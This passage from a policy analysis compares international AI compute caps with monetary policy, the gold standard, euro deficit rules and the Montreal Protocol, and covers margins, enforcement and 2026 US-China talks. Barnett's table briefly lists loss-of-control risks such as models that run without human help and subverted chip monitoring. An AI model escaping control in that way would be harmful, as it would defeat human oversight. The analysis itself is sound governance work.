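In the table, lengthening the time between reviews from one year to two cuts the training compute developers can legally use by another factor of 3.1 if the error persists, and by a factor of 1.6 if it does not. The first figure is probably more accurate in the early years of a cap, because researchers disagree about the growth rate itself. A government that does not trust any review body can still have a safe two-year schedule, but it has to start with a much lower cap.

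Very frequent reviews are worth less than the table suggests, because reviewers make mistakes too. If their estimate of current efficiency has a standard deviation of 0.2 orders of magnitude, the margin can't fall below 2.1 even if they meet every day.

A standard deviation of 0.3 is also optimistic. The Epoch AI review's 80 percent interval, from 2-fold to 50-fold a year, implies one of about 0.55. The margin would then be about 8 for one year and about 60 for two.

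Nor is 95 percent a demanding standard. If the chance of crossing the limit is 5 percent each year and the years are independent, the chance of crossing it at least once in ten years is 40 percent. Planners could instead weigh the costs directly. Let B be what society loses in a year for each order of magnitude by which the cap is lower, H the harm from crossing the limit, and σ the standard deviation of the forecast error. If m is the margin in orders of magnitude and φ is the height of the standard normal curve, the best margin satisfies

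B = (H/σ) × φ(m/σ).

The left side is what is lost by making the margin slightly larger, and the right side is the harm this prevents on average. With σ at 0.3, a margin of 3.1 is best only if H is about three times B, a ratio far too low for a catastrophe. If H is a thousand times B, the best margin is about 14. So raising the ratio of H to B more than three hundredfold increases the best margin about 4.5 times, while a second year without review triples it.

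### When uncertainty argues for smaller moves

Many central bankers believe that uncertainty is a reason to do less. The idea comes from a 1967 paper by the economist William Brainard, whose model Barlevy, in *Policymaking under uncertainty*, sets out as

y = x − (k + ε)r + u.

Here y is the distance from the target after the policymaker has acted, x is the distance the policymaker would otherwise expect, r is the size of the response and k is its average effect. The random term ε makes the response stronger or weaker than expected, and u moves the result directly. If ε has a variance of s² and u has a variance of v, the expected loss is

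(x − kr)² + s²r² + v,

which is smallest when

r = x/(k + s²/k).

The variance v has no effect on the best response. A larger s² makes the best response smaller, because using an unreliable policy more strongly adds variation to the outcome. The Banque de France quotes Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, making the same point: "in a dark room you move with tiny steps."

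The effect of lowering a compute cap is uncertain because some training methods lose much of their benefit in small runs, while developers can recover some of what they lose through distillation. Suppose officials expect effective compute to be ten times its target, and each tenfold cut in the cap reduces effective compute tenfold on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25 orders of magnitude. Brainard's formula, which penalizes overshooting and undershooting the target equally, recommends cutting the cap 8.7-fold instead of 10-fold. But if the target is a limit that officials want a 95 percent chance of staying below, the same uncertainty requires them to cut the cap about 50-fold.

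Draghi's advice also assumes that a person taking tiny steps stays roughly in place, but a body that makes only small cuts still moves towards the limit as efficiency grows.

Even where the loss is symmetric, Brainard's advice to act cautiously can backfire. Dupraz and colleagues, whose 2023 article the Banque de France summarises, point out that firms raise their prices more if they expect a timid response to inflation. In their one-off model, a cautious central bank can end up acting as strongly as it would have without the caution, with inflation further from its target. Developers who expected timid cuts to compute caps would likewise have more reason to build spare data centres.

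### When it argues for larger ones

Shupp (1976), in *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, showed that the effect of uncertainty depends on where it arises. In his model of government spending, the gap between actual and desired output follows

next gap = a × this gap + b × policy + c.

Uncertainty about c does not change the best policy. Uncertainty about b calls for a weaker policy, as in Brainard's model, while uncertainty about a calls for a stronger one. Because a multiplies whatever gap remains, closing more of the gap now makes the future less uncertain when a is unpredictable. In his second model, of wage and price controls, even uncertainty about b can sometimes call for a stronger policy.

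The monetary equivalent of *a* is the persistence of inflation. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Parameters* (Söderström, 2002) found that a central bank may do best to respond more aggressively when it does not know how long inflation will last. *Monetary Policy with Uncertain Inflation Persistence* (Brandao-Marques, Meeks and Nguyen, 2024) reached a similar conclusion for the euro area and recommended raising interest rates earlier.

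For compute, the equivalent is how quickly today's models help produce better ones. If stronger models speed up AI research, excess effective compute this year raises efficiency growth next year by an unknown amount. That is a reason to correct an excess quickly, even without a sudden jump in the loss.

Robust control, a method from engineering, selects the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. Barlevy illustrates it with a hiker who has walked a mile into a forest from a straight road and forgotten which way he came. He could walk a mile in any direction and then follow a circle around his starting point, which would bring him to the road after at most 7.28 miles. The robust route shortens this path and guarantees that he reaches the road within 6.40 miles. It avoids other shortcuts that would let him check many possible directions quickly, because they would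 make the worst case longer.

Onatski and Stock (2002), in *Robust Monetary Policy Under Model Uncertainty*, found that robust policies were more aggressive than the usual ones in most cases but not all. Barlevy argues that this aggressiveness comes from the particular models economists have used, and that robust control recommends gradual moves in Brainard's own setting. He also warns that the answer depends on which possibilities the policymaker allows for. A planner who prepares for the worst case must therefore still judge which cases are plausible. This is a serious problem for a compute cap, because a planner who allows for efficiency growth of 60-fold a year has to set the cap for the third year 216 times lower than one who allows for only 10-fold.

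A compute cap most closely resembles the problem in *An escape time interpretation of robust control* (Cho and Kasa, 2014). A policymaker wants to keep a variable from passing a critical threshold and suffers no loss until it does. The best policy is one that robust control would choose, even though the policymaker knows exactly how the system works. If a compute cap has a real danger level, the main reason for a margin is therefore that the loss jumps at that level. Better models of AI progress would shrink the margin but not remove the need for one.

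Another reason to act early is that late cuts to a compute cap may have to go below about 10^22 FLOP, where inspectors would struggle to find violations. The Federal Reserve faced a similar limit in the 2008 crisis, because interest rates could not go much below zero. Jefferson (2024), in *Economic Uncertainty and the Evolution of Monetary Policymaking*, recalls that it cut rates quickly partly because it would soon be unable to cut them further.

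### Learning from results

In the 1990s Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, suspected that new technology would let unemployment stay low without causing inflation. As Jefferson tells it, he persuaded his colleagues to put off raising rates by asking them to wait one more meeting. Inflation was above 2 percent in 1996 but lower than that in the next two years. If he had been wrong, the Fed would have seen it in the monthly figures and could have raised rates then.

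Officials can't safely put off lowering a compute cap to find out whether it is too high. Years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence that the cap is low enough, so the first clear sign of a mistake could be the catastrophe itself. A clean record may even mislead officials. Suppose the safe limit is equally likely to lie anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, in the three orders of magnitude above today's effective compute, and governments let effective compute double each year. The first doubling has a 10 percent chance of crossing the limit. If the first eight doublings are safe, the ninth has a 51 percent chance, even though officials can then point to eight years without an accident.

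Central banks have a mild form of the same problem. Jefferson cites researchers who think central banks' success in controlling inflation is part of the reason it now seems to respond less to unemployment. Good policy leaves fewer large swings in inflation to learn from. A successful compute cap leaves no comparable events, so nobody can tell from the results whether a schedule or a committee is doing better.

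Uncertainty about the limit weakens the case for frequent review. Evaluators can tell a committee how fast efficiency is growing, but not at what level the danger begins. Suppose the estimate of the limit has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. Even with perfect knowledge of efficiency, planners who want a 95 percent chance of staying below the limit need a margin of 44. With the earlier forecast errors, the margin is 52 for yearly reviews and 83 for reviews every two years. The longer interval therefore raises the margin by a factor of 1.6, compared with 3.1 when the limit is known exactly, and most of the margin is needed however often the experts meet.

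### What governments could not reverse

Barnett lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Barnett's judgement | Ways of losing control |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or large gains from running models for longer; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can run without human help |
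| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small clusters; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal to allow international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

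A cap that is too high risks the third item in the first row. If developers train a dangerous model because the cap is too high, lowering it next year will not undo the mistake. The numbers that make up a leading open model fit in about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves copies on many chips. Barnett says nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy of a model is gone. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, so governments would have to watch much smaller clusters than those used for training.

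A failure labeled "reversible" can still do lasting harm, because a government can repair its monitoring later but cannot undo what happened in the meantime. Barnett's own map of causes shows that subverted monitoring and refused inspections can each lead directly to a dangerous model. He adds that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance, and recommends acting before the evidence is clear.

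These are one researcher's judgements, and he gives no probabilities. Barnett works at MIRI and bases his analysis on its draft treaty, so his analysis is not independent support for the treaty's low cap. The claim about copying depends least on his judgement, because it follows from models being computer files.

### The costs of a cap that is too low

A cap set too low can do permanent harm, even though raising it later is easy in principle. A harmless training run that the law forbids this year can go ahead next year, but if the model would have helped to find a treatment, patients who die before then will not benefit. MIRI accepts that a threshold set too low would sacrifice "a huge amount of value", and it wants the world to have the most advanced AI that does not substantially raise the risk of catastrophe.

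A needlessly strict cap may also lose public support. Barnett expects resistance to restraint to grow as people come to depend on AI, and expects companies to lobby against it. If a government repeals the cap, effective compute may pass the limit anyway. With yearly reviews and the earlier forecast errors, raising the margin from 3.1 to 9.7 cuts the annual chance of crossing the limit from 5 percent to about 0.05 percent. But if repeal would certainly lead to a crossing, the larger margin increases the overall danger if it raises the annual chance of repeal by more than about five percentage points. Nobody has estimated how much a larger margin would raise that chance, so it may not be the safer choice.

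Governments can make a safety margin easier to bear by leaving existing models alone. MIRI's draft does this, so people would keep the models they already use and lose only the improvements. The draft compares setting the cap to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the driver should brake hard. The comparison is persuasive if there is a cliff and braking does little harm. Critics can fairly answer that nobody has shown where the dangerous level lies, and that it may be so far away that a low cap would achieve almost nothing for many years. But it may also be close, and governments that set the cap too low can raise it later.

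MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP already includes some margin. It is a fifth to a quarter of the compute used to train two near-frontier models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. MIRI did not consider even the leading models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense. However, MIRI envisioned the agreement taking effect one to two years later. If efficiency triples each year, the gap between the cap and those two models disappears in less than eighteen months. Negotiators who want to keep that margin would have to recalculate the starting cap for the day the agreement takes effect.

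## Holding states to the agreement

A central bank sets interest rates under one country's law, but an international compute cap works only if rival states obey it and can check that the others do too. No court can make the United States or China stop a training run, so each government has to find the cap worth keeping, even in years when it thinks it could win by breaking it.

### When a promise is worth keeping

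Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, studied a government that promises low inflation but could raise output once by breaking its promise. People would then expect high inflation, and until they trusted the government again, inflation would stay high without any extra output. Under a compute cap, the breach would be a forbidden training run, and the punishment would be other states no longer obeying the cap either.

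Let δ be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. If the punishment lasts one year, as in Barro and Gordon's main example, the government keeps its promise only if

gain from breaking it ≤ δ × yearly loss afterwards.

With δ at 0.9, a gain of 6 and a yearly loss of 1, the right side is only 0.9 and the promise fails. If the punishment never ends, the future losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ and so on, and the condition becomes

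gain from breaking it ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × yearly loss afterwards.

The right side is now 9, so the government keeps its word. A punishment of eleven years would be just long enough.

This assumes that the other states can still punish the breach. The public can always react to surprise inflation, but a state that secretly trained a far stronger model might gain a lead that nobody could challenge. If a breach has a 0.5 probability of producing such a lead, the punishment comes only half the time, the expected loss is 4.5, and the promise fails. With these figures, it fails whenever the government puts that probability above one in three. The MIRI Technical Governance Team warns that a state may "dash for the finish line" if it thinks nobody can stop it in time, and that others may then join the race.

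Inspectors can change this result if they act early enough. Suppose they have an even chance of stopping a forbidden run before it finishes, and other states punish the attempt even if it is stopped. The expected gain falls to 3. The breach goes unpunished only if the run finishes and proves decisive, a 0.25 probability, so the expected loss rises to 6.75.

| Situation | Expected gain from a breach | Expected later loss | Does the promise hold? |
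|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment lasts one year | 6 | 0.9 | No |
| Punishment never ends | 6 | 9 | Yes |
| Same, but half of breaches are decisive | 6 | 4.5 | No |
| Same, but inspectors stop half of forbidden runs | 3 | 6.75 | Yes |

In the last case, even a one-in-seven chance of stopping the run would be enough. MIRI's draft is meant to provide that chance by gathering chips at monitored sites and allowing inspections at 24 hours' notice. If a state still pursues superintelligence, the others may respond with sanctions, then cyberattacks, then the seizure or disabling of its hardware. These threats could deter a breach, but carrying them out against a nuclear power could start a war.

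Fear of the model also makes a breach less attractive. If a government puts the destruction of its own country at 100 on the same scale, and thinks a forbidden model has a 2 percent chance of causing it, its gain falls from 6 to 4, and it keeps the promise even if half of breaches are decisive. MIRI Technical Governance Team's *The Coalition* (2025) relies on this kind of fear. It compares the proposed agreement to wartime alliances between enemies, such as China's Nationalists and Communists, who suspended a civil war to fight Japan. It concedes that the threat from AI may not look as clear or as external as an invading army. The comparison is also weaker because the Communists had nothing to gain from a Japanese victory, while each party to a cap may hope to benefit from the technology it has agreed to restrain.

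Permanent punishment also does harm if inspectors make mistakes. Barro and Gordon point out that people cannot always distinguish a broken promise from bad luck, so a very long punishment may not be best. If false accusations had a 5 percent chance each year of ending a compute agreement for good, the agreement would have only a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. States would need a punishment long enough to deter a breach, and a way to restore the agreement after an error.

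### Gold and the wartime exception

Under the gold standard, governments promised to exchange their currency for gold at a fixed price. Britain kept the same price from 1717 to 1931, apart from two suspensions, in 1797–1821 and 1914–25. Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that such suspensions could be part of the rule. People understood that a government might stop paying out gold during a major war, provided it later returned to the old price. They kept lending because they expected the government to repay them in money worth as much gold as before. Newby (2009), in *The Suspension of the Gold Standard as Sustainable Monetary Policy*, presents a model in which the public's reaction to a broken promise is enough to make the government return to gold.

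The British government at first expected the 1797 suspension of gold payments to last for months. The war with France ended in 1815, but the Bank of England kept asking for more time and resumed full payment only in 1821. Bordo and Kydland consider the later postponements discretionary. In the United States, Congress issued paper "greenbacks" during the Civil War. An 1875 law, which passed by one vote, set a date for returning to gold, and the government met that date in 1879. Both countries returned to the old gold price even though falling prices hurt farmers and other groups, who objected loudly.

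A simple numerical rule with one well-understood exception can last for generations. Bordo and Kydland warn against adding many exceptions, because they make the rule harder for the public to follow and lead people to doubt that the government intends to keep it.

They also describe the gold standard as essentially a domestic commitment. A government that kept to it could borrow more easily, whatever its neighbours did. A government that is the only one obeying a compute cap gets little in return, since its rivals can train the models it has given up. Unlike the gold standard, a cap cannot have a wartime exception, because governments would most want stronger models during a war. After a war, a government can withdraw paper money until its currency regains its old value in gold, but it cannot be sure of withdrawing every copy of a dangerous model.

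Britain abandoned its promise of a fixed gold price in 1931, when more than a fifth of insured workers were unemployed and defending the price required high interest rates. Other countries also left gold in the following years. Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs found in 1985 that the countries that devalued early generally recovered sooner. During the Depression, keeping the fixed price did more harm to a country's economy than abandoning it.

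### The euro area's 3 percent limit

Countries that share the euro worry that one member's debts will become a problem for all of them. The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 therefore set limits of 3 percent of GDP (a country's yearly output) for government deficits and 60 percent for government debt. The two limits are consistent if GDP grows by about 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, because a government that borrows 3 percent of GDP every year then ends up with a debt of roughly 0.03/0.05, or 60 percent of GDP. If GDP grows by only 3 percent, the same deficit leads to a debt of about 100 percent. Like a schedule for a compute cap, the limits relied on a growth rate that nobody could guarantee.

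The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997, which Germany had pushed for, set out a procedure that could end in fines. Finance ministers from the member states voted on its main steps. Portugal broke the deficit limit in 2001 and raised its sales tax the next year to get back under it. Germany and France exceeded the limit in 2002 and again in 2003, when both had deficits of about 4 percent of GDP. In November 2003 the European Commission recommended moving them closer to sanctions, but the ministers refused and put the procedure on hold.

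In 2004 the European Court of Justice annulled the decision to put the procedure on hold, but it did not require the ministers to adopt the Commission's recommendations. In 2005 governments changed the pact to allow longer deadlines and more mitigating factors. Nobody had disputed that France and Germany were over the limit. The procedure failed because other governments decided whether to enforce it, and some of them had deficits of their own and all of them needed French and German goodwill.

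Simple numerical limits also depend on honest reporting. In October 2009 a new Greek government announced that the year's deficit would be about 12.5 percent of GDP. The previous government had forecast 3.7 percent, and the final figure was about 15 percent. European statisticians could question the accounts Greece published, but a secret training run would not appear in any accounts.

Under a 2011 reform, a fine that the European Commission recommends for a euro member takes effect unless a large majority of ministers vote against it. Spain and Portugal came close to paying fines in 2016, but the Commission recommended fines of zero and the ministers agreed. No country has yet paid a fine for an excessive deficit. The rules adopted in 2024 keep the limits of 3 percent of GDP for deficits and 60 percent for debt, and give each country its own spending path over four to seven years.

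The limit did have some effect. Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender found in a 2018 paper for the International Monetary Fund that deficits clustered around 3 percent, with fewer large deficits and fewer surpluses than they would have expected without the limit. A limit that governments often break may still restrain them on average. That helps with public debt, which builds up over many years, but it helps much less with compute if a single run far above the cap can do the damage.

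### How the ozone treaty moved its dates

The strongest precedent for regular review is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, gases found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the late 1990s. It also required the parties to reassess its limits at least every four years, starting in 1990, with advice from expert panels. The panels now cover the state of the ozone layer, the effects of ozone loss, and the technology and cost of replacing the chemicals.

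| Year of decision | Limit on the main CFCs in industrial countries |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Half of 1986 levels from mid-1998 |
| 1990 | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| 1992 | Complete phase-out by 1996, with narrow exemptions |

The parties could move so quickly because the treaty distinguishes between adjustments and amendments. An adjustment changes the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt it. Originally, that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. Six months after formal notice, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. An amendment, which can add a new chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it.

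The adjustment of June 1990 took effect about eight months later. The United States did not ratify the 2016 amendment to cut HFCs, another group of gases, until 2022. In the running example, efficiency about doubles in eight months and grows 729-fold in six years. If every cut in a compute cap needed ratification, efficiency gains would soon make the cap ineffective. A treaty modeled on the Montreal Protocol could let the parties lower the cap by adjustment and require an amendment to restrict something new, such as the compute used to run finished models.

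In practice the parties to the Montreal Protocol have relied on consensus, and several things made it easier to reach. Companies found substitutes for the controlled chemicals, so each cut cost less than governments had feared. Rich countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch, and the treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. It also helped that no government could gain a decisive advantage over its rivals by making more refrigerant.

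Scientists can also measure CFCs in the air without anyone's permission. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since 2012, although production should have ended. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after governments and scientists drew attention to it. The ozone layer could survive the six years it took to discover the violation, but violations of a compute agreement would have to be discovered much sooner, and air measurements can't detect a training run.

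The voting rule would also be hard to copy. If votes depended on computing power, as they once partly depended on consumption, the United States could probably block any adjustment by itself. If each country had one vote, a coalition of small states could outvote both superpowers, which are unlikely to sign on those terms. MIRI's draft instead lets either superpower veto a change.

### Yearly bargaining or a lasting mistake

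A fixed schedule for a compute cap would require one hard negotiation instead of one every year. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose thresholds for regulation ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. The proposals attach different duties to these levels, which explains part of the gap, but the range is ten-thousandfold even among people who all want an agreement, so governments would probably not settle the number quickly. If they reopened it every year, any state whose consent was essential could demand something in return each time, perhaps on a matter unrelated to AI.

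A schedule also makes a breach easier to recognise. Once inspectors have established the size of a run, states can tell whether it exceeded the published figure without having to agree about algorithms. This matters in Barro and Gordon's model, because other states can punish a broken promise only if they know it was broken.

By contrast, when a government revises a number, others may wonder why. In 1834 the United States changed the official value of gold from 15 to 16 times that of silver, when the market ratio was about 15.5. The old ratio was clearly too low, but the new one was too high. Bordo and Kydland ask whether this was a mistake or a deliberate use of discretion. Gold-producing states had urged the change, and one historian thought President Jackson's supporters wanted to discredit the Second Bank. If an expert body lowered a compute cap by more than the published tests implied,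 a rival that had just filled its data centres might suspect an ulterior motive.

However, a schedule that proves wrong weakens the states' reasons for keeping it. In the earlier case, a breach gains 6 and the punishment never ends. If efficiency grows faster than planned, the cap protects everyone less, so a state loses less when the agreement collapses. Once the yearly loss falls from 1 to 0.5, the total future loss is 4.5, which is less than the gain of 6, and the promise fails. If efficiency grows more slowly than planned, the cap forbids harmless, useful models. A breach might then gain 10 instead of 6, and the promise fails again. Governments with a good reason to leave are also harder to punish, because other governments may sympathise.

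States may also be harder to hold to a schedule that runs out. Bordo and Kydland note that economists usually find good policies hard to sustain by reputation alone if everyone knows the last period in advance. In the running example, the cap may become unenforceable after about four years. If states expect the agreement to be worthless after that, the most they can lose by breaking it now is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 3.1. That is too little to prevent a breach that would gain them 6, even if no breach is ever decisive. The states would need to know at the start what would replace the cap, such as limits on research or on smaller clusters of chips.

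Expert review can correct the cap before states give up on it, but only if the state that benefits from the error agrees. A formula in the treaty would avoid the yearly vote, but the states would have to trust the same test results. Estimates of efficiency growth differ so widely that a schedule nobody can correct seems unlikely to keep rivals in the agreement for long. A late correction may still be better than a breach, provided the cap keeps falling as planned while the states argue.

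### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China are talking about AI risks, but they have not announced any limit on training. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, official discussions resumed in May 2026, the first since 2024. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The dialogue is meant to "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to their statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The statements do not mention compute, inspections or penalties.

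Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help prepare for a shared cap, which would need tests that both governments accept.

After the meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). On the Chinese side, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety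 and for AI to remain under human control. A promise about who makes military decisions would not limit how powerful the models become, and it would be very hard to verify.

Trump has given mixed signals about going further. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said both leaders want regulations, but VOA also quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, and Beijing objected. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent argued that American developers need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A common cap would reduce that lead, because it would limit both countries' models to the same maximum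 size.

The voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which six American companies signed, contains no cap either and places no obligation on China or any other state. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The law firm Arnold & Porter is a little more hopeful, noting in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

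The companies have since accepted some dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that they would hire outside auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee at each company review its compliance by the January date. The announced controls are meant to monitor how models behave and keep them from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, so a company could meet all these deadlines while training a model of any size.
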